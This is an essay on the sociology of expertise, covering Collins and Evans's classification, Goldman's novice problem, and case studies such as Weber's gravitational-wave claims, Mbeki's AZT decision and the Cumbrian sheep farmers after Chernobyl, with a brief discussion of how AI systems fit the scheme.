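# Interactional expertise and meta-expertise: how people who cannot do the work judge those who can

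## The problem of judging experts, and Collins and Evans's classification

People who cannot do a job often have to decide whether to trust someone who can. This old practical problem is behind the classification of expertise that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, began to publish in 2002 and set out at length in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. They sort expertise by how people acquire it and by what it lets them do. Their classification includes interactional expertise, which is fluency in the spoken language of a specialist field, good enough for sound technical judgement, whether or not the speaker can do the work. It also includes meta-expertise, which people use to judge experts or their claims.

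Jurors face this problem whenever both sides in a trial bring an expert witness. Crease (2007), in *Experts*, describes trials in which all the witnesses say that they represent the scientific community and that the other side's experts are hired guns, which leaves the jury to guess. Legislators face the problem more and more often. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide written for Australia's parliament, report that the country's House of Representatives considered fewer than 30 pieces of legislation a year in its first five years. Between 2008 and 2012 the average was 220 a year, on subjects that included greenhouse gas storage and nuclear terrorism. A member in 1901 could probably follow the account of distilling in the Distillation Act, but few members today could check the geology behind a gas storage bill.

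In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives a precise version of the problem, which he calls the novice/2-experts problem. A novice listens to two people who both claim expertise but contradict each other. The novice has no opinions about the subject, or too little confidence in them to use them as a check, and cannot become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to believe one of the two over the other. He finds the same question in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Scientists who judge one another are better placed than novices because they can compare a colleague's claims with their own opinions, and then rely on the colleagues who pass that check to assess others whose work is further from their own.

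Listening to experts argue gives a novice limited help, because much of what they say in support of their conclusions is what Goldman calls esoteric. The novice cannot tell whether it is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. The novice can still observe how the exchange goes, for instance that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence of superior expertise, though he concedes that a well-coached witness can give the same impression. He lists four further sources of evidence: how many other experts agree, how third parties rate the two (including through credentials), what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before. All four are evidence about people, and a novice can gather them without understanding the subject.

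### Why sociologists took up the problem

From the early 1970s, a school known as the sociology of scientific knowledge tried to explain how scientists come to agree that a claim is true, without using the claim's truth as part of the explanation. The reason, according to Collins (2018) in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, is that an analyst who says scientists believe a claim because it is true is only saying that they believe it because the analyst and everyone else believe it, which explains nothing. The method produced detailed studies of scientific disputes, but it did not explain why anyone should value scientists' advice above other people's if scientists have no special access to the truth. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, called this "the pressing intellectual problem of the age".

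That paper divides the history of the field into three waves, a division it admits is a caricature. In the first, the age of authority (the 1950s and 1960s), social analysts tried to explain and reinforce the success of science. A good scientific training entitled people to speak with authority in their own field and often in others, and technical decisions were made from the top down. The second wave, the age of democracy, began in the early 1970s and continues. Its studies showed that experiments and theories alone do not end scientific disputes, and that people without formal qualifications sometimes know things that certified experts need.

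Collins and Evans credit the second wave with solving the "problem of legitimacy" by showing, through case studies, why decisions should not rest on certified experts alone. But the same studies blurred the boundary between experts and the public, and nobody had a principled reason to limit participation at any particular point. Collins and Evans call the question of how far participation should extend beyond certified experts the "problem of extension". In 2002 they described it as an academic problem that might become a practical one, and by 2024 they thought it had. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) argue that populist attacks on scientific experts fit uncomfortably well with their own discipline's calls to democratise science.

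The second wave could not supply the missing limit because its analysts treated "expert" as a title that people win or lose during a dispute. On that view, nobody can say who the experts were until the dispute is over. Collins and Evans call this the expert's regress, and they object that it identifies experts too late. A government that has to say whether beef is safe to eat must choose its advisers now, since political decisions are made faster than scientific consensus forms.

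Collins and Evans propose a third wave, the age of expertise. The first wave separated certified scientists from everyone else. Collins and Evans instead separate people who have specialist experience of the matter in hand from people who don't, regardless of certificates. By this standard, some farmers and patients count as experts on a given question and most scientists do not, because scientists count as ordinary citizens on any subject but their own.

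The line applies only to the technical part of a decision. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) separates a technical phase, which produces knowledge about the world, from a political phase, which settles preferences and priorities and in which everyone with a stake has a claim to take part. The phases are two aspects of one decision and need not happen one after the other. Politics inevitably influences the technical phase. For example, the historian Steven Shapin found that brain scientists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw features in the brain that matched their positions in local politics. Collins and Evans accept this finding but maintain that it would still have been wrong to consult Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain.

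In his foreword to *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies*, edited by Caudill, Conley and colleagues (2019), Collins recalls that colleagues attacked the paper for bringing back technocracy, and that he and Evans considered giving up the whole programme. The charge fails if taken literally, because the rule that Collins and colleagues propose allows governments to ignore expert advice as long as they do not misrepresent how strong the consensus behind it is. A review of the 2007 book in *American Scientist* makes a better objection, which is that the scheme works when one specialty is clearly the relevant one, but much less well when several specialties and their go-betweens compete. Someone then has to decide whose experience counts. Collins, Evans and Weinel would give that job to practitioners of the field, together with social scientists who understand how expertise works.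 This is sensible enough, but someone must still choose those practitioners and social scientists.

### Expertise as something a group passes on

Anyone who bases the boundary on experience has to explain what experience gives people. Collins and Evans say it is mainly tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words. People mostly acquire it by spending time with those who have it. Most cyclists, for example, cannot say how they keep their balance. Socialisation means picking up such knowledge by taking part in the life of a group. Small children learn their first language this way, as well as when to interrupt and how close to stand.

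A form of life, a term from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, is a group's shared way of acting and the concepts that make sense of it. People wash their hands before cooking because they have the idea of germs. An observer without that idea would see them wetting hands that already looked clean. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) traces his whole approach to the philosopher Peter Winch, who made the same point using the example of surgeons in an operating theatre.

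An expert, on this account, is someone who has become fluent in a form of life by living in it, however common that fluency is. Speaking fluent English is an expertise even in England, where it goes unnoticed, and driving remained one after it stopped being a specialist's accomplishment. Groups of experts can also nest inside one another. English speakers include physicists, who include gravitational-wave physicists, who include the designers of the detectors' mirror suspensions. But Collins points out that wearing brown shoes is not an expertise, because nobody needs socialisation to do it.

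Collins and Evans treat expertise of this kind as real, which sets them against two other views. One holds that expertise is a label that others confer. Collins and Evans reply by describing the work of sociologists like themselves. A fieldworker arrives in a laboratory unable to follow the talk, works hard to learn it, and sometimes gives up because the science is too difficult. Nobody would do this if expertise were only a matter of reputation. The argument establishes that fieldworkers acquire something, but leaves open how well it equips them to judge.

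The other view ties expertise to truth. For Goldman, an expert has a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, has more of them (or fewer false ones) than the vast majority of people, and can apply them to new questions. Collins objects that experts disagree all the time. If two camps of physicists hold largely opposite views on the main questions of their field, at least one camp must fall short of Goldman's definition, and no one can say which while the dispute lasts. If expertise instead means membership of a group, both camps are experts, and alchemists were experts in alchemy. The two views are closer than they look, because Goldman also allows a weak sense of "expert" that covers people who know the evidence and the state of opinion thoroughly but are mostly wrong.

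Collins and Evans leave truth out of their account of expertise, so astrologers count as experts in astrology, because they too have a form of life that takes time to learn. To keep astrologers out of technical decisions, Collins and Evans need a separate judgement about which fields to admit, and they say they have almost nothing to offer on it. They suggest that a field should be continuous with the science at issue, and beyond that they state a preference for the kind of society that trusts science. Knowing that two experts are both fully socialised members of a field also doesn't help Goldman's novice decide which to believe when they contradict each other. The classification does help by listing what a person might use to judge experts.

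### The Periodic Table of Expertises

The list appeared in the 2007 book as the "Periodic Table of Expertises". It is meant to include every kind of expertise that can bear on a public decision about technology. In the version below, the last column marks the entries that require tacit knowledge of the field being judged.

| Group | Entry | What it is | Tacit knowledge of the field? |
|---|---|---|---|
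| Ubiquitous expertises | (many) | What people learn by growing up in a society, such as its language and manners | No |
| Dispositions | Interactive ability | Ease in talking with others, which helps a person put interactional expertise to use | No |
| | Reflective ability | A readiness to think about what one has learned, with the same effect | No |
| Specialist expertises | Beer-mat knowledge | Isolated facts that a person can recite but not use | No |
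| | Popular understanding | A grasp of a field's main ideas from popular books, journalism and broadcasts | No |
| | Primary source knowledge | Knowledge from reading technical papers without contact with practitioners | No |
| | Interactional expertise | Fluency in the field's spoken language, good enough for sound technical judgement | Yes |
| | Contributory expertise | The ability to do the work and so add to the field | Yes |
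| Meta-expertises, external | Ubiquitous discrimination | Judging experts with the social knowledge of any competent member of society | No |
| | Local discrimination | The same, improved by long proximity to the people or institutions in question | No |
| Meta-expertises, internal | Technical connoisseurship | Judging the products of a practice from experience of them, without being able to make them | Yes |
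| | Downward discrimination | Judging someone who knows less about the same matter | Some technical understanding |
| | Referred expertise | Applying contributory expertise from one field indirectly in another | Yes, at least of the judge's own field |
| Meta-criteria | Credentials | Certificates of training or competence | No |
| | Experience | Time spent doing the work or judging its products | No |
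| | Track record | Past successes and failures | No |

Collins particularly stresses the break between primary source knowledge, which anyone with a general education and access to a library can acquire, and interactional expertise. Interactional expertise takes long immersion among the people who do the work, because they know things about their field's literature that it does not contain, such as which published papers they all ignore.

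The meta-expertises divide similarly into external and internal kinds. External ones use social knowledge to reach a technical judgment. As Thomas and Buckmaster put it, they let people who cannot judge what to believe decide whom to believe. Internal ones require some familiarity with the subject itself. In 2011 Collins and Martin Weinel added two kinds that are not in the 2007 table. Domain-specific discrimination is the social knowledge that practitioners use to judge one another, and sociological discrimination is a trained analyst's use of knowledge about how science is organised.

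Much of what Goldman's novice relies on is in the bottom row, which Collins rates low. Some experts have no credentials, and those in new or disputed fields, where the public most needs help, seldom have a clear track record. He puts more weight on the general social knowledge by which people know to ask astronomers, not astrologers, about the stars. That knowledge is sound for choosing between fields but gives little help in choosing between two astronomers who disagree, which is the case Goldman had in mind.

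Collins and Evans's table also divides contributory expertise into mimeomorphic skills, which mimicry can reproduce because they need no social understanding, and polimorphic skills, which a person must adapt to social context. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) describe polimorphic skills as ones machines cannot master. In 2016 Collins still described fluent speech by computers as a distant dream. Computers now converse fluently on almost any subject, and in some fields AI systems produce results that no human practitioner had achieved.

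Goldman's definition can include an AI system, if one grants that it has beliefs, because what matters is that it gets new questions right. Collins's definition depends on a life spent among other practitioners, and it is far from obvious that training on a group's writings amounts to that. Judging is also difficult when the best practitioner is not human, because downward discrimination needs a judge who knows more than the one being judged, and interactional expertise needs practitioners to talk to. It is unclear how much of Collins and Evans's table would still apply in that case.

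## What reading alone can teach about a field

Anyone who can use a library can reach the three lowest levels of specialist expertise in Collins and Evans's table. In *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans describe these as levels of knowledge because readers reach them with tacit knowledge they already have. Each level lets a person do different things, and each can lead to a different mistake when scientists disagree.

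### Gravitational waves at three levels

The search for gravitational waves, which Collins has studied since 1972, is a good example. These waves are tiny distortions of space and time that spread from violent events such as exploding stars.

*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of the 2007 book, compares beer-mat knowledge to what people need for a pub quiz. "Einstein predicted gravitational waves" is a fact of this kind. Someone who knows only this can win a point, but cannot say how to look for a wave or what would count against a claim to have found one. The fact also simplifies the history, since Einstein at one time thought that his theory did not predict the waves (Franklin 2010, *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*). Around 1970, a beer mat could just as easily have said that the American physicist Joseph Weber had detected them.

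A reader with popular understanding can explain that Weber used two detectors far apart because a passing wave should disturb both, while a slammed door disturbs only one. The reader also knows that other groups failed to find Weber's signals and that by about 1975, as Collins (2011) tells it, no one believed Weber, who died in 2000 without changing his mind. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* restrict this level to settled science. In a live dispute, a reader at this level is likely to expect one decisive experiment, because popular accounts tend to leave out the years of argument. Almost everyone now accepts that physicists have detected gravitational waves, as Times Higher Education's *Harry Collins is voting to back scientific values* records, but they used instruments of a different design and far greater sensitivity than Weber's. The same reader might suppose that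 the detection proved Weber right.

Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg (2017) say in *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* that such knowledge requires diligent reading of a specialty's journals. This reading can teach a great deal. Franklin's history draws largely on published papers, from which a reader learns that Weber reported about a thousand times more events than Einstein's theory allowed. Six other experiments found nothing, and the groups behind them swapped data and programs to check one another. Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences, and he once reported coincidences between two detectors whose recordings were made four hours apart. A reader at this level can follow all of this and repeat it accurately. The likely mistake is to think that a dispute is still active because papers about it keep appearing.

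### Why certainty grows with distance

People outside the small group working on a disputed question become certain of the answer sooner than those inside, a pattern sociologists of science sum up as "distance lends enchantment". Collins and Evans call that group the core-set, and it often contains only a dozen scientists or half a dozen laboratories. Its members reach certainty slowly because they constantly hear one another's objections. Everyone else hears about the dispute through conversations, journals and the news, which all condense it. Outsiders also must make decisions. A funding body either pays for cold-fusion research or doesn't, and once it has chosen, people find it harder to maintain their remaining doubts.

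In the short term, scientists in neighbouring specialties are the most certain about a result. The public and students pick up that certainty later, the public from popular books and students from textbooks that leave out the years of argument. If a dispute becomes public early, people who are used to finished science see scientists arguing and changing their minds, and lose confidence in them.

The saying describes a tendency, and insiders do eventually become certain. The physicists Kafka and Schnupp, whom Franklin quotes, made their experiment as similar as possible to Weber's and published their last negative result in 1978. They wrote that the non-existence of the pulses Weber had proposed "became obvious a long time ago".

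It also describes people who depend on digests, since popular sources tend to make a question look settled too early. Someone who reads the technical literature can easily make the opposite mistake and think a question is still open after the people involved have stopped arguing about it, because journals keep every side of the argument in print.

### Papers that practitioners ignore

In 1996 Weber and B. Radak reported in the physics journal *Il Nuovo Cimento* that pulses in Weber's detectors matched gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from space that were then unexplained. The result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if physicists had believed it. Towards the end of the 1990s Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about the paper and could not find one who had read it. His survey was informal, but the citations also suggest that few physicists read the paper. By August 2015 Google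 Scholar listed eight, of which three were Collins's own discussions of the paper, one came from a journalist and one from Weber's wife, the astronomer Virginia Trimble.

Physicists ignored Weber's paper because they knew from one another that the field had stopped trusting his detections twenty years earlier. A reader could not have learned this from the paper itself, which Collins and colleagues describe as, on its face, perfectly respectable and even exciting work.

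Even professionals can misjudge literature slightly outside their own specialty. As a young physicist, Luis Reyes-Galindo, one of the three authors, helped to write a paper that took a definition of acoustic radiation pressure from a 1978 article. The article had many citations and had appeared in a highly ranked journal, and the senior co-author, who had published in acoustics, approved the reference. A referee told them that the article dealt with "a silly polemic" of the 1970s and that citing it might revive the dispute. Collins and colleagues admit that this referee's opinion is their only evidence of the article's low standing.

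Citation counts do not solve the problem. The 1978 article had 93 citations by 2015, and Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, which set off the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, had 2,142. A reader learns equally little from a lack of citations, since about 11% of published papers in high-energy physics theory are cited by no one except their own authors.

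Franklin's history makes Weber's paper a weaker example than it first appears. A reader in 1996 who checked the literature of the 1970s would have found the failed replications and a 1978 review that called Weber's interpretation of the events erroneous. Collins has objected that Franklin relied only on published sources, whereas Collins's own interviews make Weber look much less isolated. A writer for the history-of-science blog Shells and Pebbles finds this defence of Weber unconvincing. On the main question, the published record and the interviews both lead to the conclusion that Weber had not seen gravitational waves.

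Reading alone cannot tell an outsider why a published argument went unanswered. In 1976 Weber answered the charge that he had adjusted his signal threshold until he got a positive result, and he presented data to show that the choice of threshold made little difference. Franklin found no published reply. Weber's critics had stopped caring, but to an outsider the silence could also mean that they had no answer.

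An outsider also could not safely adopt the rule "ignore Weber", because he kept some credibility on one subject after losing it on another. In 1984 he claimed that a crystal small enough to hold in one hand could detect neutrinos, particles that normally pass through almost anything. Physicists thought the theory was wrong, yet referees let him publish, and four groups tested the claim between 1992 and 2006 and found nothing.

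### Mbeki and AZT

The best-known case of a reader reaching the wrong conclusion had far worse consequences. In 1999 many South Africans wanted their public health service to provide AZT, an antiretroviral drug that other countries gave to pregnant women with HIV to reduce the risk of passing the virus to their babies. On 28 October President Thabo Mbeki told one of the houses of parliament why the government was holding back. He mentioned lawsuits against the drug and "a large volume of scientific literature" on its toxicity (*Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces*, 1999). He had asked the health minister to investigate, and he urged members to read the literature on the Internet so that everyone could start from the same information.

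Mbeki followed his own advice. In *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, Weinel (2009) quotes him describing how he ploughed through papers with dictionaries around him and phoned the health minister to ask what words meant.

Some papers did criticize AZT. A case study by INGSA (2017), an international network for science advice to governments, mentions influential studies of severe side effects, including bone marrow failure. But according to Collins, in *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, specialists had only ever disagreed about long-term treatment. By the end of the 1990s, hardly anyone in mainstream science objected to a short course for pregnant women. The few who did could still publish in fringe journals, and their papers looked like any others on a screen. Weinel cites an estimate that the resulting delay caused about 35,000 avoidable HIV infections in babies between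 2000 and 2005. Collins and colleagues mention 10,000 avoidable deaths.

In May 2000 Mbeki set up a 33-member advisory panel on AIDS. A South African scientist told Weinel that about 16 of the members were dissidents, who denied that HIV causes AIDS or that antiretrovirals help, and that these were more or less all the dissidents in existence. The other half were a small sample of the world's AIDS scientists. The panel thus gave a tiny minority the same weight it seemed to have online.

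Weinel's explanation is that science is mainly an oral culture. Scientists decide which results to believe at conferences and in workshops, and a solitary reader misses this. Whether Mbeki found the papers himself or campaigners gave them to him matters a good deal to what the case proves, although Weinel says it does not really matter. On the South African site Politicsweb, an opponent of AZT writes that the manuscript of his book *Debating AZT* moved Mbeki to investigate the drug. If so, Mbeki began with one side's selection of the evidence.

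The literature as a whole supported using AZT to protect babies. A search of medical databases turns up one peer-reviewed paper from the 1990s which argues that the drug's risks outweigh its benefits, and hundreds which describe the risks and still conclude that it is worth using for this purpose. Collins and Weinel count such a search as sociological discrimination, a trained analyst's skill, but a patient amateur could do much of it. Mbeki also had a quicker way to check the drug's standing, since the Mail & Guardian reported the manufacturer's statement that South Africa's own Medicines Control Council had approved it. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a selection of the literature than against learning from reading in general.

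### When reading is enough

Reading works well when practitioners no longer disagree, because what is in the textbooks then matches what is accepted in the laboratory. It can also be enough when a paper's flaw is visible in the text. Wakefield's paper, for example, contained no evidence about the MMR vaccine. Its results came from a tiny sample and concerned only a possible link between autism and measles virus in the gut. Anyone who read it with moderate care would have understood the evidence better than most journalists who covered the story.

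Mbeki's speech contains a better example of an outsider's reasoning than its notorious passage on AZT. He discussed a police claim that victims reported only one rape in 36, from which people had concluded that South Africa had more than 1.8 million rapes in 1997. Mbeki said the police could not explain where the figure of 36 came from. If he was right, the total had no basis, and someone with no training in criminology could see that. The true number could still have been high.

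Open data would allow more of this kind of checking. Franklin suggests that the only way to test Weber's 1976 defence may have been to let another physicist reanalyse his data. An outsider with the skill to reanalyse the data would not have needed to know what anyone thought of Weber.

Outsiders have corrected scientists, but reading alone explains few of the famous cases. Collins accepts that sheep farmers, farm workers who used herbicides and AIDS patients have all improved technical decisions, and he attributes this to their experience. He also grants, according to *Defending Expertise* in Issues in Science and Technology, that non-specialists can sometimes see that someone is distorting the normal scientific process. The tobacco industry did this when it paid for research to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer, and its funding of the research exposed it.

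Collins's way of scoring readers also works against them. He and his colleagues compare a reader's judgement with what practitioners believe at the time, not with what is true, so an outsider who is right before the specialists counts as wrong. The physicists Collins asked about how they dismiss a fringe paper knew this danger, and one mentioned the risk of missing "an unknown Einstein". Collins argues in defence that current consensus is the best guide for governments that cannot wait. This is a good argument about policy, but it doesn't show that well-read outsiders are usually mistaken about the science.

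### Whether software can supply the missing weighting

Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg tried to find out whether a machine could spot the papers that practitioners ignore. Ginsparg founded arXiv, the server where physicists post papers before publication, and its software flags doubtful submissions for human review. The software first checks whether a paper's vocabulary matches that of an existing research community, then whether the author uses common words as its members do. Between July 2014 and July 2015, arXiv rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the software had flagged 88% of the rejected papers it could process.

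It did not flag Weber's 1996 paper, the 1978 acoustics article, or a 1989 report of gravitational waves from an exploding star, which would have required the star to convert 2,400 times the mass of the Sun into energy. The authors picked a few papers by hand because they knew of no automatic way to find more, so the test shows that such papers can get through but not how often. They also said that systems with more information might do better.

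An AI system that answers questions has far more information than word counts provide, including what people have written about a paper. Collins has published several accounts of Weber's paper, so the system's answers can include the fact that physicists ignored it. Because of those accounts, Weber's paper is no longer a fair test. A fair test would use papers that specialists dismiss in conversation and nobody has written about. In 2008, for example, three physicists posted a new analysis that supported the 1989 report, and by 2015 its only citation was in a footnote to a doctoral thesis. A system limited to the published record has no more information about such papers than a human reader has.

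An AI's answer is also a digest, like the news reports and conversations that outsiders have always used to follow science. If Collins and Evans are right about why distance lends enchantment, people who rely on such answers will become certain sooner than people who read the papers, unless the answers include the objections as well as the conclusion.

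## Contributory expertise: who can do the work, with or without credentials

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and so add to it, and nobody acquires it from papers alone. In the sciences, most people who have it also have a degree, but Collins and Evans argue that the degree does not make them experts. The physicists in a core-set have run the experiments or worked on the theory relevant to a disputed question. They have no certificate for this experience, and their qualifications are the same as those of other physicists who know little about the question.

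If experience distinguishes experts from other scientists, it should also count when people without degrees have it. Collins and Evans call such people experience-based experts. They avoid the common phrase "lay expert" because a layman is by definition not an expert. Long experience of something anyone can do, such as lying in bed in the morning, does not make people experts, because the experience must give them a skill that others lack.

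Scientists sometimes readily accept experts without credentials. When Jacques Benveniste claimed that water could keep a biological effect after dilution had removed the active substance, scientists brought in stage magicians to help judge the work. Collins and Evans think this may have been sensible, since magicians know more about deception than scientists do, but it may also have been a way to dismiss an unwelcome claim without the long work of testing it.

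### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

The standard example of experience-based expertise is a group of sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land received radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) describes interviews with them.

Thunderstorms brought the caesium down in early May 1986, and government scientists said at first that it would have no effect. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000 (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas for three weeks.

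The scientists chose three weeks because a lamb excretes caesium fast enough to halve its contamination about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram would therefore be below 450 after 21 days if it took in no more caesium. The scientists assumed it would take in no more, because in the clay soils they knew, caesium binds to the soil and stays out of the grass. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, and scientists had studied erosion in such soil but not the chemical behaviour of caesium in it. In peat, caesium stays mobile, roots take it up, and the sheep eat it again. In July the ministry extended the ban indefinitely. Nisbet says that the restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms across the United Kingdom, while Wynne gives a figure of over 4,000. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012.

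The farmers understood how a hill farm works through the year. They have to sell their lambs in late summer and autumn, before the animals use up the scarce valley grass. The scientists kept expecting contamination to fall and advised farmers to delay sales and keep their lambs on the valley grass, which was cleaner than the high pasture. One farmer told Wynne that the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days", and the damage would have carried over into the next year's breeding. The ministry then let farmers sell contaminated sheep if they marked them, but the price of marked sheep collapsed. Some farmers who had waited as advised also lost compensation because they had not sold in time.

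The farmers were most clearly right about an experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread different concentrations of it on hillside plots and fenced sheep into each plot to compare their contamination. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given.

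Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, in some respects more than the ministry's scientists had. The bentonite trial supports this conclusion. But Collins and Evans go beyond Wynne's evidence when they credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. Wynne reports that hardly anyone had paid attention to contamination on the high hills before Chernobyl. The knowledge he documents is about flocks, grazing and the farming year.

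That knowledge would not have corrected the three-week forecast either, because the mistake was about soil chemistry. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about the problem and warned the government, but the official advisory system favoured a physicist's way of thinking and ignored them. The government failed to listen to farmers without credentials and, if the ecologists are right, to credentialed scientists as well.

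The farmers never learned to put their objections in scientific terms, but the AIDS activists whom the sociologist Steven Epstein studied in San Francisco did. On Collins and Evans's reading, the activists got a say in how researchers tested treatments only once they could speak the language of the relevant science. Collins and Evans think outsiders should not always have to learn that language. Two groups can combine their knowledge as long as one of them understands the other's talk, so the ministry's scientists could have learned from the farmers. Failing that, a Greenpeace scientist or someone like Wynne could have spoken for the farmers.

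Nisbet describes researchers from a local ecology institute in Cumbria who eventually visited the farms, sometimes for days, and talked openly about what they did not know. The farmers came to trust them, though they never trusted central government.

### Separating expertise from a stake in the outcome

The farmers had a claim to be heard as experts and another as owners of the sheep. Collins and Evans separate the two with a thought experiment in which a group of London financiers buys the farms as a weekend retreat just before the accident and keeps the farmers on as managers. Much of the stake in the outcome passes to the financiers, while the farmers keep all the expertise. The financiers then have a right to take part in the political phase of the decision, but only the farmers have earned a place in the technical phase, where people contribute on merit.

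The two claims also differ in practice. A survey or a solicitor can represent stakeholders. Experts have to respond to surprises as the work goes on, so they can't send anyone less expert in their place.

Separating the phases sometimes means involving the public less. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman invited viewers to conclude that the method of transport was safe. Other experts noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact and that the flask's wagon had no wheels. Rails could have pierced the flask, and wheels could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Viewers could not have known that these details mattered. Collins and Evans would have left the interpretation to experts,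 including some who represented environmental groups.

Because this division does not settle which specialties belong in the technical phase, *Expertise revisited, Part II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) distinguishes political framing from technical formulation. Political framing decides which question to ask and how urgent it is. Technical formulation, which the paper assigns to technical experts, decides which kinds of expertise bear on the answer. The paper assumes that everyone in Cumbria wanted the sheep to be free of contamination as soon as possible, so the framing was not in dispute. The scientists treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes and their interactions with soil and plants. If they had treated it as a problem of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, they would have had to include the farmers.

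Collins and colleagues use the same distinction to answer Epstein. They agree that researchers would not have changed their drug trials without political pressure from activists, but they say the change was in the technical formulation.

The distinction can also expose political aims that people present as technical ones. Campaigners prevented the disposal at sea of the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation. Collins and colleagues say that all parties to the technical debate later agreed that disposal at sea would have done less ecological harm than disposal on land. They accept that keeping the sea free of industrial waste on principle is a legitimate political aim, but object to anyone defending it as a finding about pollution.

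### Who decides what the question is

Wynne (2008) thinks that Collins and Evans have misread his work. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?*, he denies ever having claimed that the public knows better than scientists on scientific questions. He objects that official bodies reduce disputes about technology, such as those over genetically modified crops, to disputes about risk, and then put public opposition down to ignorance of the risks. Deciding what an issue is about, he writes, "is not a specialist issue", and every citizen is entitled to take part in it.

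Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the place of science in law and politics, takes a similar view. In *Technologies of Humility*, she puts framing first among the matters that governments should assess with more modesty about what they know. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she argues that insisting on the superior authority of science will not restore public trust, and she recommends involving more people in framing policy questions.

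Collins and colleagues accept much of this. They would let all citizens take part in political framing, and they quote Wynne in support. This answers the charge that they would let experts choose the question, but not Wynne's further objection that public concerns cannot all go into a separate political phase, because many are about science itself, including exaggerated claims about what it can predict. The farmers' complaint that scientists were too sure of themselves was partly about how officials had treated the farmers, but it was also a sound technical criticism of the three-week forecast.

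The end of the sheep restrictions also makes the separation look difficult. For about 25 years the authorities checked whether each sheep exceeded 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. International guidance published in 2007 and 2009 recommended assessing the radiation dose people would actually receive. The Food Standards Agency, by then responsible for food safety, estimated that highly exposed consumers would receive less than 0.09 millisieverts a year on average if it lifted the controls, against a reference level of 1 millisievert. It consulted farmers, the meat industry and the public, then removed the controls because it judged them out of proportion to the risk.

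Estimating a dose is technical work, but deciding that the risk no longer justified the burden on farmers also required a judgement about priorities. The agency reached that judgement partly by changing what it measured. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that scientists formulate a problem differently depending on how it is framed, and that it can take political action to make them reformulate it. They do not explain how to tell, during a dispute, whether people are arguing about the technical question or about priorities.

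In a 2025 exchange in the philosophy journal *Diametros*, Alberto Giubilini, Rachel Gur-Arie and Euzebiusz Jamrozik give the public a stronger role. As Watson (2025) summarises their view in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, nobody has expert authority on matters of public interest without public trust. They think that immersion in a field, which Collins and Evans emphasise, is not enough, because an expert on such matters must also recognise how a decision affects people's interests. Watson replies that a person with a better view of something is better placed to describe it, even if nobody believes the description. The bentonite trial supports Watson, because the farmers were right about the fenced sheep although the people in charge did not treat them as experts.

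The exchange began with a case that also supports part of Wynne's argument. Britain's vaccination committee did not recommend COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15, because it was uncertain about their safety. Days later the government authorised them, citing wider concerns such as disrupted schooling. Watson points out that the two bodies were answering different questions, since the committee considered medical risks and benefits while the government weighed them against those wider concerns. More medical expertise would not have settled how much weight the government should give to schooling.

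### When several specialties compete

The reviewer in American Scientist (2008) objects that Collins and Evans's scheme suits cases where a single specialty is clearly relevant. The reviewer cites the thousands of lawsuits over whether Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, caused birth defects, which led to a landmark US Supreme Court ruling in 1993. Judges had to decide whether to hear evidence from epidemiology, animal experiments, structural chemistry and the combined reanalysis of earlier epidemiological studies. Each kind of evidence has its own contributory experts, so a judge cannot decide which kind should count just by identifying those experts.

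Collins and colleagues rely on their mixed group of practitioners and social scientists to judge which expertise is relevant. They do not trust politicians or the public to do this, and cite Laetrile, a discredited cancer remedy that won popular support. Nor do they trust scientists to do it alone, because of what happened to the sheep farmers in Cumbria. But in a case like Bendectin, the practitioners belong to the competing specialties, and each group is likely to think its own methods relevant. Cumbria had the same difficulty, since a panel of radiation scientists might have left out the ecologists as well as the farmers. The proposal would bring more kinds of knowledge into the discussion, but it doesn't meet the reviewer's objection.

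### Contributing without practising

The reviewer also asks who counts as a contributor to a scientific innovation, and mentions technicians, clerks, patent lawyers, critics and members of grant panels. Collins and colleagues' answer covers some of them. In their view, a driver who delivers heating fuel to a laboratory and someone who solves a set of equations to order both help the research, but neither has contributory expertise in it because they don't need to understand what the research is for.

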